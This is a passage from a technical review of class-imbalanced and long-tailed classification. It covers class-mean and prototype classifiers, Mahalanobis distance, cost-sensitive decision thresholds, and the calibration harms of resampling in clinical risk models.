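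Two simulation studies by Blagus and Lusa confirm the direction of the bias on imbalanced data. In *Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (2010), they trained several classifiers on 80 examples, including one that compares distances to class means after scaling each variable. The classifiers assigned most new examples to the larger class unless the classes were very different. Imbalance barely affected the class-mean classifier when they generated only 40 variables, but its recall on the smaller class fell when they generated thousands and kept the 40 that differed most between the classes. Large differences between sample means arise by chance more often when one class is small, so this selection favours variables on which the smaller class's mean is inaccurate.

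Blagus and Lusa also found that repeating examples of the smaller class made almost no difference to the class-mean rule. This follows from the formula, since repeated examples add no information about the true mean. Discarding examples of the larger class did equalise recall, because it makes both means equally inaccurate.

Blagus and Lusa continued this work in *Improved shrunken centroid classifiers for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (2013) with a method that moves each class mean towards the overall mean and ignores variables on which no difference remains. They simulated 10,000 variables with variance 1, gave the classes equal priors, and made the class means differ by 1 on 100 of the variables. With 90 training examples of one class and 10 of the other, recall was 95% for the larger class and 11% for the smaller.

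The numbers fit the formula well, since it gives a penalty of $10{,}000/10 = 1{,}000$ for the small class and 111 for the large one, and the difference is almost nine times the squared distance of 100 between the true means. Shrinking the means should have helped, but the usual tuning procedure minimises the overall error rate, which is low when nearly everything is assigned to the larger class. The procedure therefore applied almost no shrinkage and kept over 9,000 useless variables. When Blagus and Lusa tuned the shrinkage by the geometric mean of the two recalls, about 600 useless variables remained, and recall was 63% for one class and 64% for the other.

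A better estimate of the mean also reduces the penalty. Goswami, Magistri and colleagues (2026), in *Project and Mix*, average each class's image mean with CLIP's features for a written description of the class. If $G$ is the squared distance between the description's features and the true image mean, and the image mean has weight $\lambda$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\, G + \lambda^2\,\frac{V_k}{n_k}$$

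This is smallest at $\lambda = G/(G + V_k/n_k)$. With $G = 20$ and a total variance of 100, the best weight for the image mean is 0.5 with five images and 0.99 with 500. Mixing reduces the error of the five-image mean from 20 to 10, so the class would still look farther away than it is, but by half as much. On ImageNet, Goswami and colleagues found that mixing lowered the error of means computed from one to 16 images per class, most of all with very few images. Their classes all had the same number of images, so they did not test whether mixing makes recall more equal on long-tailed data.

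### Several clusters and unequal spread

A single mean can also misplace the boundary when a class has several clusters. Suppose one bird species has two plumages, centred at 0 and 8 on one feature, and a second species is centred at −3. All three clusters have a standard deviation of 0.5. A boundary at −1.5 separates the species almost perfectly, but NCM averages the two plumages to 4 and puts the boundary at 0.5. It then mislabels 84% of the birds with the plumage centred at 0, and recall for the first species is 58%. A trained linear classifier could find the better boundary because its weights aren't fixed by the class means.

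Using several prototypes per class as a remedy is difficult for rare classes, because splitting five images into clusters leaves even fewer for each prototype. *Rebalancing with Calibrated Sub-classes (RCS)* (2025) therefore finds clusters only in the larger classes. It uses the means and variances of clusters near a rare example to generate artificial examples for the rare class. *UniPROT* (2026) selects a set of representative training examples without using their labels, gives them all equal weight, and classifies new inputs by the nearest one. It improved results on minority classes in MNIST and long-tailed versions of CIFAR compared with k-medoids, a standard selection method whose prototypes have unequal weights.

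NCM also assumes that every class has the same spread. If two means are four standard deviations of the common class apart, and the rare class is twice as spread out, a boundary at the midpoint gives 97.7% recall on the common class but 84% on the rare one. Moving the boundary to equalise recall gives about 91% on both and barely changes mean recall.

With many dimensions, the spread itself can help to identify a class. Aoshima and Yata describe a rule that picks the class with the smallest

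$$\frac{\|f(x) - m_k\|^2}{\hat{V}_k} + \log \hat{V}_k - \frac{1}{n_k}$$

It can separate two classes with the same mean if their total variances differ enough. In the simulations with unequal class sizes and spreads, it beat the simpler correction when the data were close to normal, but did badly when extreme values were more common.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BAPE*, estimate a separate spread for each class while the network is training. They scale all features to length one and model each class by a mean direction and a concentration $\kappa_k$, which is high when the class's features point in similar directions. Bayes' rule then gives the score

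$$\kappa_k\,\hat{m}_k\cdot f(x) - \log C(\kappa_k) + \log\pi_k$$

where $\hat{m}_k$ is the mean direction and $C$ a normalising function. The last term can hold whatever class proportions are expected in the test set. Du and colleagues compute the directions and concentrations from running averages of the features instead of by gradient descent.

Small samples also distort the estimate of concentration, which depends on the length of the average feature vector. In a high-dimensional space, the average of five random directions has a length of about 0.45, compared with 0.045 for 500. Without further correction, the five-image class would therefore look about 12 times as concentrated as the 500-image class. Du and colleagues stabilise the estimates by adding imaginary observations, but they add them in proportion to class size, so the correction is no stronger, relative to class size, for five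 images than for 500.

Du and colleagues report consistent improvements over existing methods on both CIFAR sets, ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist. Their final predictions combine this classifier with one trained by logit adjustment, and the two classifiers share a feature extractor, so the improvement does not come from class means alone.

### Mahalanobis distance

The usual reply to the complaint about spread is Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in feature space relative to how much the features vary along it:

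$$d_k(x)^2 = \big(f(x) - m_k\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(f(x) - m_k\big)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix of the features. In the earlier example of two species with one noisy and one reliable feature, NCM had 63% recall. Mahalanobis distance raises this to 84%, the same as the best linear boundary, using only the class means and one covariance matrix.

Giving each class its own covariance matrix does not work for rare classes. Five images provide at most four independent directions of variation, so in 2,048 dimensions the matrix has no inverse. *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* (2026) notes that a covariance estimated from so few images is also very sensitive to outliers, and that sampling artificial features from it can make classes overlap. The paper's method blends features of images from the same rare class before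 estimating the covariance.

Most methods instead pool the covariance over all classes. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) does this to detect images that belong to none of the training classes. It first scales all features to length one, because feature length can depend on class frequency, and keeps a separate mean for each class. Goswami and colleagues also pool the covariance, and add a multiple of the identity to keep the matrix invertible. But on long-tailed data, pooling assumes that rare classes vary in the same way as common ones. The many-shot classes of ImageNet-LT hold 77% of the images, so they would largely determine the pooled matrix.

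Mahalanobis distance does not remove the penalty for small classes either. It rescales every direction to variance 1, so error in a class mean adds $d/n_k$ to the squared distance on average, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 2,048 features, this is 410 for a class of five images and 1.6 for a class of 1,280. The two class means would have to be 20 standard deviations apart to outweigh the difference. Adding a multiple of the identity to the covariance lowers the penalty, but anyone who uses this distance on long-tailed data should also subtract it. Aoshima and Yata find a bias of the same form in a classifier that estimates each feature's variance separately for each class.

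### Learning the prototypes

Instead of correcting the class means, one can use them as a starting point and train them. Sharma and colleagues, in their 2023 work on prototype classifiers, freeze the network and give each class a prototype $c_k$, which starts at the class mean. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, with minus half the distance as the logit:

$$\ell(y, x) = -\log\frac{e^{-\frac{1}{2}d_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{-\frac{1}{2}d_k(x)}}, \qquad d_k(x) = \|f(x) - c_k\|$$

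The distance is not squared. For a fixed set of prototypes this makes no difference to the prediction, since the nearest prototype is the same either way, but it changes how training moves them. Writing $p_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial c_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{1}[k = y] - p_k(x)\big)\,\frac{c_k - f(x)}{\|c_k - f(x)\|}$$

The fraction at the end has length one, so an image pulls its own class's prototype with a force of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_y(x))$ and pushes every other prototype away with a force of $\tfrac{1}{2}p_k(x)$. (Sharma and colleagues state these forces without the factor of one half that their loss implies.) Neither force can exceed one half, however far away the image is. With squared distance, the gradient would be multiplied by twice the distance, so a single outlier could move a prototype a long way.

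Because of these pushes, a prototype is learned from images of other classes as well as its own, like a trained weight vector and unlike a class mean.

Training on the same images cannot directly correct the penalty for small classes, though. A training image contributes to its own class mean, which brings the mean closer to it. In the example with a total variance of 100, a new image of the five-image class lies at an average squared distance of 120 from its class mean, but a training image lies at only 80. The rare class therefore looks closer than it should during training, and the loss does not reflect the penalty on new images. Sharma and colleagues use random crops and other alterations of the training images, which should reduce this effect.

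They add two refinements. One divides the squared difference in each feature, or channel, by a learned number $T_i$:

$$d_k(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\big(f(x) - c_k\big)_i^2}{T_i}}$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal matrix. A large $T_i$ gives feature $i$ almost no weight. All classes share the same $T_i$, so examples from common classes help show which features are reliable for rare classes too. Sharma and colleagues also tried separate values for each class, which did worse, they think because the classes no longer shared this information.

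The other refinement is logit adjustment, which adds $\tfrac{1}{4}\log n_k$ to each logit during training and omits it at test time. Because the training batches already sample every class equally, the offset goes beyond what Bayes' rule requires. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it gives the smallest class a logit advantage of about 1.15 over the largest. This may help because it works against the small-sample penalty, although Sharma and colleagues do not give this reason.

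### Results on CIFAR-100-LT

Sharma and colleagues trained a small network for 200 epochs with strong weight decay. They then trained the prototypes for a single epoch, because more lowered accuracy. At an imbalance ratio of 100, recall in percent was:

| Last layer | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.1 | 46.1 | 11.3 | 46.1 |
| NCM | 76.5 | 50.4 | 14.1 | 48.7 |
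| Learned prototypes | 74.0 | 55.2 | 24.5 | 52.6 |
| With channel scales | 70.8 | 55.3 | 28.6 | 53.1 |
| With logit adjustment | 69.3 | 54.6 | 32.7 | 53.2 |
| With both | 70.2 | 55.9 | 33.9 | 53.4 |

NCM raised few-shot recall by less than 3 points, although it removes the class prior from the scores. Learning the prototypes on the same features added another 10 points and lowered many-shot recall by only 2.5 points. So the features contained information about rare classes that the class means did not use. The small-sample penalty could explain much of the difference, but feature deviation would also lower NCM's recall on rare classes. Subtracting $\hat{V}_k/n_k$ from NCM's distances on these features would be an easy way to test the small-sample explanation.

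The two refinements mainly move recall from common to rare classes. Together they raise few-shot recall by 9.4 points and lower many-shot recall by 3.8, while overall accuracy rises by 0.9.

At least one figure in the last row appears to be wrong. The dataset has 35 many-shot, 35 medium-shot and 30 few-shot classes, so the three group figures give an overall accuracy of 54.3%, not 53.4%. The row with channel scales is off by less, and the other rows match to within 0.1 points. Sharma and colleagues also used the same images for validation and testing on this dataset, which would inflate the results if they chose their settings on those images.

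Squared distance did badly even with both refinements, giving 39.9% many-shot recall, 8.1% few-shot recall and 24.0% overall. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to outliers, which fits their gradient formula. Training starts from class means that already reach 48.7%, so the problem must lie in how the prototypes moved, not in squared distance as a way to compare classes. A learning rate that suits plain distance could also be far too high for squared distance, whose gradients are about 20 times as large at a distance of 10. Squared distance has succeeded in prototypical networks, but there training adapts the features and every prototype is a class average, so the results do not conflict. With cosine distance, learned prototypes did nearly as well overall as with plain distance, at 52.1%, but had only 24.8% few-shot recall.

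Training also moved the prototypes steadily apart. Pairs of rare classes still ended up closer together than pairs of common classes.

### Tuned weight decay as a rival

A method that keeps the softmax layer has similar accuracy to learned prototypes. In 2022, Alshammari and colleagues proposed training the network with carefully tuned weight decay, then retraining the last layer with weight decay and a cap on the length of its weight vectors. Sharma and colleagues built on the same kind of features. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

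| Method | CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 50 | CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 10 | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight decay, original last layer | 46.08 | 52.71 | 66.03 | 48.6 | 65.4 |
| Tuned weight decay, retrained last layer | 53.35 | 57.71 | 68.67 | 53.9 | 70.2 |
| Learned prototypes | 53.41 | 57.75 | 69.12 | 54.9 | 70.6 |

The methods are practically tied on CIFAR-100-LT at imbalance ratios of 100 and 50, and the largest gap is one point, on ImageNet-LT. A softmax layer whose weight vectors are kept short achieves almost the same accuracy, so these results do not show that distances are a better basis for a last layer than dot products.

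The features made a larger difference than the choice between these two last layers. On CIFAR-100-LT, features trained with strong weight decay scored about 9 to 10 points higher than features from ordinary cross-entropy training with all three last layers tested. Learned prototypes rose from 44.1% to 53.4%, the retrained softmax layer with weight decay and a length cap from 43.4% to 53.3%, and cRT from 41.3% to 50.1%.

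Learned prototypes give higher recall than plain class means on ImageNet-LT, especially for few-shot classes. Sharma and colleagues report 62.0% many-shot and 27.6% few-shot recall for the nearest-class-mean classifier, against 63.5% and 42.7% for learned prototypes.

Their iNaturalist table lists 61.7% for softmax and 63.1% for NCM, but the networks trained for different lengths of time. Both figures match results from Kang and colleagues, whose softmax network had trained for 90 epochs and whose NCM network had trained for 200. With 200 epochs for both, NCM is 2.7 points worse than softmax, rather than the 1.4 points better that the table shows. The NCM row also uses different features from the learned prototypes, so the 7.5-point gap between them does not measure what learning the prototypes adds.

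### Combining class means with learned weights

In *Long-tail Recognition via Compositional Knowledge Transfer*, Parisot, Esperança and colleagues (2021) trained an angle-based classifier on ImageNet-LT. Its learned weight vectors did better on common classes, while class means did better on rare ones. The researchers combined the weight vectors and means without further training. For each class, they used its mean to find similar common classes, averaged the learned weight vectors of those classes, and added the result to the class's own mean and weight vector. This raised recall on rare classes by up to 5 points and left recall on common classes about the same.

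Moving a rare class's prototype towards similar common classes, like mixing in a text description, adds information that does not depend on the rare class's few images. But it can also make the classes harder to tell apart. Terven and colleagues suspected a related problem when artificial boundary features they built from prototypes lowered few-shot recall.

More recent methods treat the prototypes of common and rare classes differently or push all prototypes apart. *Enhancing Features in Long-tailed Data Using Large Vision Model* (2025) trains the features of common classes to form compact groups around their prototypes. The prototypes of rare classes are less reliable because they come from few images, so the method refines them first. One of its losses also pushes the features of rare classes away from their prototypes to keep those features varied.

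*PRiSM* (2026) corrects the prototypes of models, such as CLIP, that have been adapted with a few labelled images. When it increased the total number of images but kept the class proportions severely skewed, the bias in the prototypes grew. The small-sample penalty cannot explain this, because doubling the images in every class halves $V_k/n_k$ and should make plain class means less biased. The prototypes in these experiments came from adaptation methods that train on the imbalanced images, so more data also gave the common classes more influence on training. Moving the prototypes further apart improved accuracy, and the improvement grew with the number of images.

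## The case for keeping the ERM classifier

Learned prototypes and retrained last layers both aim to raise mean recall, which is a different goal from minimizing total errors. If new images arrive in the training proportions and all errors are equally bad, the most accurate rule picks the class with the highest probability given the image. ERM estimates these probabilities, and to the extent that it estimates them well, balancing can only add errors.

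### Accuracy in the training proportions

On the balanced ImageNet-LT test, NCM beat the ERM classifier by 47.3% to 44.4%. In the training set, however, many-shot classes hold 77.1% of the images, medium-shot classes 21.5% and few-shot classes 1.4%. Weighting each group's recall by these shares gives

$$\text{ERM: } 0.771\times 65.9 + 0.215\times 37.5 + 0.014\times 7.7 \approx 59.0\%$$

$$\text{NCM: } 0.771\times 56.6 + 0.215\times 45.3 + 0.014\times 28.1 \approx 53.8\%$$

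The order reverses here, with ERM ahead of NCM. Out of 10,000 such images, NCM gets about 200 more medium- and few-shot images right but about 720 fewer many-shot images. The other replacements, cRT (58.0%), learnable weight scaling (57.0%) and τ-normalisation (56.1%), also score below ERM.

These estimates use group averages, which don't distinguish a class of 1,280 images from one of 101. ERM's recall probably rises with class size within the many-shot group too, so its real lead may be larger.

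Direct measurements support this. In *Cross-Domain Empirical Risk Minimization for Unbiased Long-tailed Classification*, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2021) deleted images from the balanced test sets until the sets were long-tailed like the training data. They then compared ordinary cross-entropy with several balanced methods, including TDE, which removes the average feature direction before computing the logits. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT in percent.

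| Imbalance ratio of the test set | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.7 | 65.2 | 61.4 | 58.0 | 49.0 |
| TDE | 63.0 | 61.6 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 51.8 |
| Learnable weight scaling | 60.6 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
| τ-normalisation | 59.6 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 54.6 | 49.6 |

ERM leads even at a test ratio of 5, far milder than the training ratio of 256. On CIFAR-100-LT, with training and test sets both at a ratio of 100, ERM reached 66.4% and the best balanced method 60.8%. The balanced methods caught up sooner on this dataset as the test ratio fell, and some were slightly ahead at a ratio of 5.

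Balancing also makes predictions of rare classes less likely to be correct. On the balanced ImageNet-LT test set, average precision on few-shot classes was 60.7% for ERM and 41.3% for learnable weight scaling. Both figures would be much lower if the test set had the same class proportions as the training set, because there would be fewer rare images relative to the common images that could be mistaken for them. For learnable weight scaling, a rough calculation from the group averages gives a precision of about 14% if all the images wrongly given few-shot labels are medium-shot, and about 4% if they are all many-shot.

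### Balanced error as a choice of prices

A few-shot label that is wrong nine times out of ten may still be worth having if missing a rare case is very costly. Balanced error assumes that it is. Rewriting the definition as an average over examples shows the price:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k P(\hat{y}\neq k \mid y=k) = \sum_k \frac{1}{K\pi_k}\,P(\hat{y}\neq k,\; y=k)$$

The right-hand side is the expected weighted error, where missing an example of class $k$ has weight $1/(K\pi_k)$. With two classes in proportions 95 to 5, missing a rare example has weight 10 and missing a common one has weight 0.53, so the rare miss counts 19 times as much. In ImageNet-LT, missing one image from a five-image class counts as much as missing 256 images from the largest class.

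These error penalties come from counting examples, so they change whenever the counts do. If a clinic starts screening twice as many healthy people, the penalty for a missed case doubles relative to that for a false alarm, even though the disease is no more dangerous than before.

Balanced error is the right measure when each class as a whole matters equally, however many examples it has. In a survey of which species live in a forest, for example, it might be reasonable to give each of a hundred deer photographs a hundredth of the weight of the only lynx photograph. Balanced error is also right when the training frequencies are an accident of how the data were collected and the classes will be equally common in use. In most other cases, it is better to specify how much each kind of error matters.

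### Setting the threshold from costs

Charles Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives the rule for doing so. Let $p$ be the probability that an input is rare, $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of missing a rare case and $c_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of a false alarm, with no cost for correct answers. Answering "common" costs $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$ on average, and answering "rare" costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{alarm}}$. The cheaper answer is "rare" when

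$$p > \frac{c_{\text{alarm}}}{c_{\text{alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

Equal costs give ERM's threshold of 50%. A miss that costs 19 false alarms gives 5%, the balanced threshold in the 95-to-5 example, and one that costs four gives 20%. Applying all three thresholds to that example gives the following total costs per 10,000 cases, counted in false alarms:

| Threshold | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 4 | A miss costs 19 |
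|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ERM) | 400 | 1,430 | 6,540 |
| 20% | 560 | 1,180 | 4,280 |
| 5% (balanced) | 1,590 | 1,820 | 3,010 |

If the choice is only between ERM and the balanced rule, ERM is better until a miss is about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. So a rare class can matter several times as much as a common one and still not justify balancing.

With more classes, let $c_y$ be the cost of missing class $y$. The best rule picks the largest $c_y\,p_y(x)$, which means adding $\log c_y$ to each logit. Logit adjustment is the special case $c_y = 1/\pi_y$. Sometimes the cost also depends on the wrong answer: mistaking one poisonous mushroom for another does less harm than calling it edible. The rule then picks the answer $k$ with the lowest expected cost,

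$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \sum_y C(k, y)\,p_y(x)$$

where $C(k,y)$ is the cost of answering $k$ when the truth is $y$. All of these rules need accurate probabilities.

### What balancing does to predicted probabilities

This matters most in medicine, because doctors often use the predicted risk itself. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) point out that treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Different patients and hospitals may choose different thresholds, and one calibrated model can be used with all of them.

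One study used logistic regression to predict ovarian cancer from a patient's age and two properties of the tumour. The training data covered 2,695 women, of whom 518 had cancer. The study tried balancing these data by discarding common examples (undersampling), repeating rare ones (oversampling), or creating artificial rare ones on the line between two real ones (SMOTE). None of these methods improved the ranking of patients by risk. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random woman with cancer scores above a random woman without it, was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing.

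After balancing, the predicted risks were much too high. Making them right on average would require subtracting between 1.32 and 1.50 from the log-odds, compared with almost nothing for the uncorrected model. The shift expected from Bayes' rule is $\ln(2177/518)$, about 1.44, because balancing multiplied the odds of cancer in the training data by about four. At treatment thresholds of 30% or more, the balanced models did more harm than treating no one, by a measure that weights unnecessary treatments according to the threshold.

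Balancing raised the share of cancers found, which was only 31% for the uncorrected model at a threshold of 50%. But lowering that model's threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, gave about the same result as balancing, with 69% to 75% of cancers found and 74% to 78% of healthy women correctly cleared.

The distortion grows with the imbalance. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, cites a model trained with a weight of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else. If such a model fits its weighted data well, it predicts a 50% risk for a person whose true risk is 1 in 125.

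The warning also applies beyond logistic regression. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 settings with six learning methods, including random forests and support vector machines. In every setting, models trained without a correction were calibrated at least as well as models trained with one.

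In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published risk models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The median change in the area under the ROC curve from balancing was 0.01 or less. Balancing raised the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, by 0.029 to 0.080. One task was to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the participants had. Undersampling left one model's area under the curve at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for every participant would have scored about 0.04, so the model still ranked people well, but its probabilities were less accurate than that constant prediction.

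Undersampling improved ranking in one case, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where the ranking score rose from 0.88 to 0.91. That dataset has 3.7 million measurements, so it was large enough to lose the discarded cases without much harm. The Brier score still worsened, from 0.016 to 0.118.

Research on balancing methods has mostly overlooked this drawback. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of imbalanced classification, none of which reported calibration. In the paper's own benchmark on tabular data, SMOTE did better than training without resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that rewards equal recall across classes, but in only 34.3% on the area under the precision-recall curve. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling did better than SMOTE even on the equal-recall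 measure.

However, *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work finding that standard calibration procedures underestimate the probabilities of minority examples. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reply to the same line of work that scoring probabilities on rare examples alone is misleading, because a model that gave every patient a risk of 100% would get a perfect score.

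ERM's probabilities are not always good. Most of the clinical models are small and use tabular data, whereas image networks are often overconfident. On CIFAR-100-LT, Sanchez Aimar and colleagues found an average gap of 32 points between the confidence and accuracy of a plain cross-entropy network. Adding mixup alone cut the gap to 9.6 points. They measured both gaps on the balanced test set, so part of each comes from the change in class frequencies between training and testing. Even so, anyone applying Elkan's rule to an image network should first check its calibration on held-out images with the class proportions expected in use.

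### Correcting probabilities after balancing

Defenders of balancing can answer that the distortion is reversible, because the offset for a known change in class proportions works here too. With two classes, if a model trained with a rare-class share of $\pi'$ reports a probability $q$, and the true share is $\pi$, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}$$

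If a model trained on balanced data gives a case an 80% probability of belonging to the rare class, that probability falls to 17% when adjusted for a population where the rare class makes up 5% of cases. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* tests a correction for models trained on balanced data, using simulations and data from a stroke trial, and finds that the corrected probabilities are generally better than the uncorrected ones. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also removed nearly all of the average error in their simulations by refitting only the intercept on the original data.

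The formula assumes that balancing changed only the class frequencies. SMOTE breaks this assumption because its artificial cases also change what the rare class looks like. Random forests can break it too. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that the same kind of correction fails for a forest trained on undersampled data. The forest's average prediction varied with settings such as the number of variables tried at each split.

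The alternative is to fit a correction to held-out data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tests this for random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the SMOTE models' scores reduced their gap to 0.021.

That figure makes SMOTE with recalibration look better than no resampling, but Liu did not report results for recalibrated models without resampling. The recalibrated SMOTE models had a slightly better Brier score than the models without resampling (0.108 versus 0.111), but they were slightly worse at ranking cases (area under the ROC curve of 0.848 versus 0.850) and labelling them (rare-class F1 score of 0.511 versus 0.530 at a 50% threshold).

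Liu also attributes the worst result, a gap of 0.395 on a dataset with an imbalance ratio of 70, mainly to the tiny training sets that undersampling leaves, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave a gap of 0.397. But that sample has the same distorted class frequencies, so the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the small sample size.

Carriero and colleagues found in simulations that recalibration did not always correct the miscalibration caused by balancing. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that even when recalibration works, balancing first is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking, which it rarely did in the clinical studies. The case is less clear in long-tailed image recognition, where some balanced training methods improve the features. Post-hoc logit adjustment avoids the problem because it keeps the original probabilities, which can still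 be used with any other weighting of errors.

### Why distances to class means are not probabilities

NCM produces a distance to each class mean rather than a probability. Converting these distances into probabilities requires assumptions that applying NCM does not test. Sharma and colleagues assume that each class is normally distributed with variance 1 around its prototype, and their formula leaves out the class prior.

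Suppose an image lies at squared distances of 100 and 110 from two class means. With equal priors and a variance of 1 in every direction, the nearer class has a probability of 99%. With a variance of 4, the probability is 78%. Using unsquared distances in the formula, as Sharma and colleagues do, gives 56%. NCM picks the nearer class in all three cases, so its accuracy can't show which probability is right.

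Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes, a softmax over the similarities can never give any class a probability above about 0.7%. Multiplying the similarities by a number greater than 1 raises this limit, but that number has to be chosen or learned.

One can model each class as a Gaussian with a shared variance, as in linear discriminant analysis, fit that variance on held-out images, and add the log of each class's expected frequency to its score. This gives class probabilities that can be used with Elkan's rule. The probabilities for rare classes will still be too low unless one also corrects for the error in their estimated means.

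### When the test frequencies are unknown

All of the corrections so far require knowing how common each class will be, though a rough estimate is sometimes enough. On ImageNet-LT, the group recalls imply that ERM and NCM have equal accuracy when about half of the images come from many-shot classes. ERM is more accurate above that share, and NCM is more accurate below it. A cautious user with no estimate might look at the worst case, a test set made up entirely of few-shot classes, where ERM's accuracy would be about 8% and NCM's about 28%.

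Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by training a new network on the answers of two others. Their method, xERM, gives the new network two targets for each image: the true label and the prediction of a balanced model. If $\ell_{\text{ERM}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bal}}$ are the losses of an ERM model and the balanced model on that image, the true label gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\ell_{\text{ERM}}^{\gamma}}{\ell_{\text{ERM}}^{\gamma} + \ell_{\text{bal}}^{\gamma}}$$

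and the balanced prediction gets $1-w$. With $\gamma = 2$, an image on which ERM has twice the loss of the balanced model gives 80% of the weight to the true label.

With TDE as the balanced model, xERM matched ERM's 67.7% accuracy on the ImageNet-LT test with a ratio of 50. On the balanced test, it reached 54.1%, compared with 49.0% for ERM and 51.8% for TDE. Its many-shot recall equalled ERM's, at 68.6%, while few-shot recall rose from 15.0% to 27.5%. xERM's features also seem to be better than ERM's. When Zhu and colleagues froze the features and trained a new last layer on balanced data, accuracy was 58.9% with xERM's features and 56.5% with ERM's. But when the balanced model was one that subtracts the log prior, xERM fell 3.1 points short of ERM on the CIFAR-100-LT test with a ratio of 100.

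Sanchez Aimar and colleagues instead average the logits of three networks, each trained with an offset that suits different class proportions. The three offsets might suit the training proportions, equal proportions and the reversed training proportions. In the average, the first and third offsets cancel, which leaves a balanced classifier. A similar ensemble, SADE, can also use unlabelled test images to adjust how heavily it weights each of its three networks. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-LT in percent. In the tail-heavy test, the classes that were rare in training are common.

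| Method | Head-heavy test, ratio 50 | Balanced test | Tail-heavy test, ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ERM network | 66.1 | 48.0 | 27.6 |
| SADE, fixed weights | 65.5 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| SADE, adjusted to unlabelled test images | 69.4 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| Sanchez Aimar and colleagues, frequencies unknown | 67.6 | 59.8 | 50.8 |
| Sanchez Aimar and colleagues, frequencies known | 72.5 | 59.8 | 56.9 |

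Three networks are usually more accurate than one, so comparing the two ensembles with ERM exaggerates the benefit of their methods. Comparing each ensemble with and without information about the test set is fairer. Knowing the exact class frequencies in the test set added 4.9 points on the head-heavy test and 6.1 on the tail-heavy one, while SADE gained 3.9 and 3.3 points from unlabelled test images.
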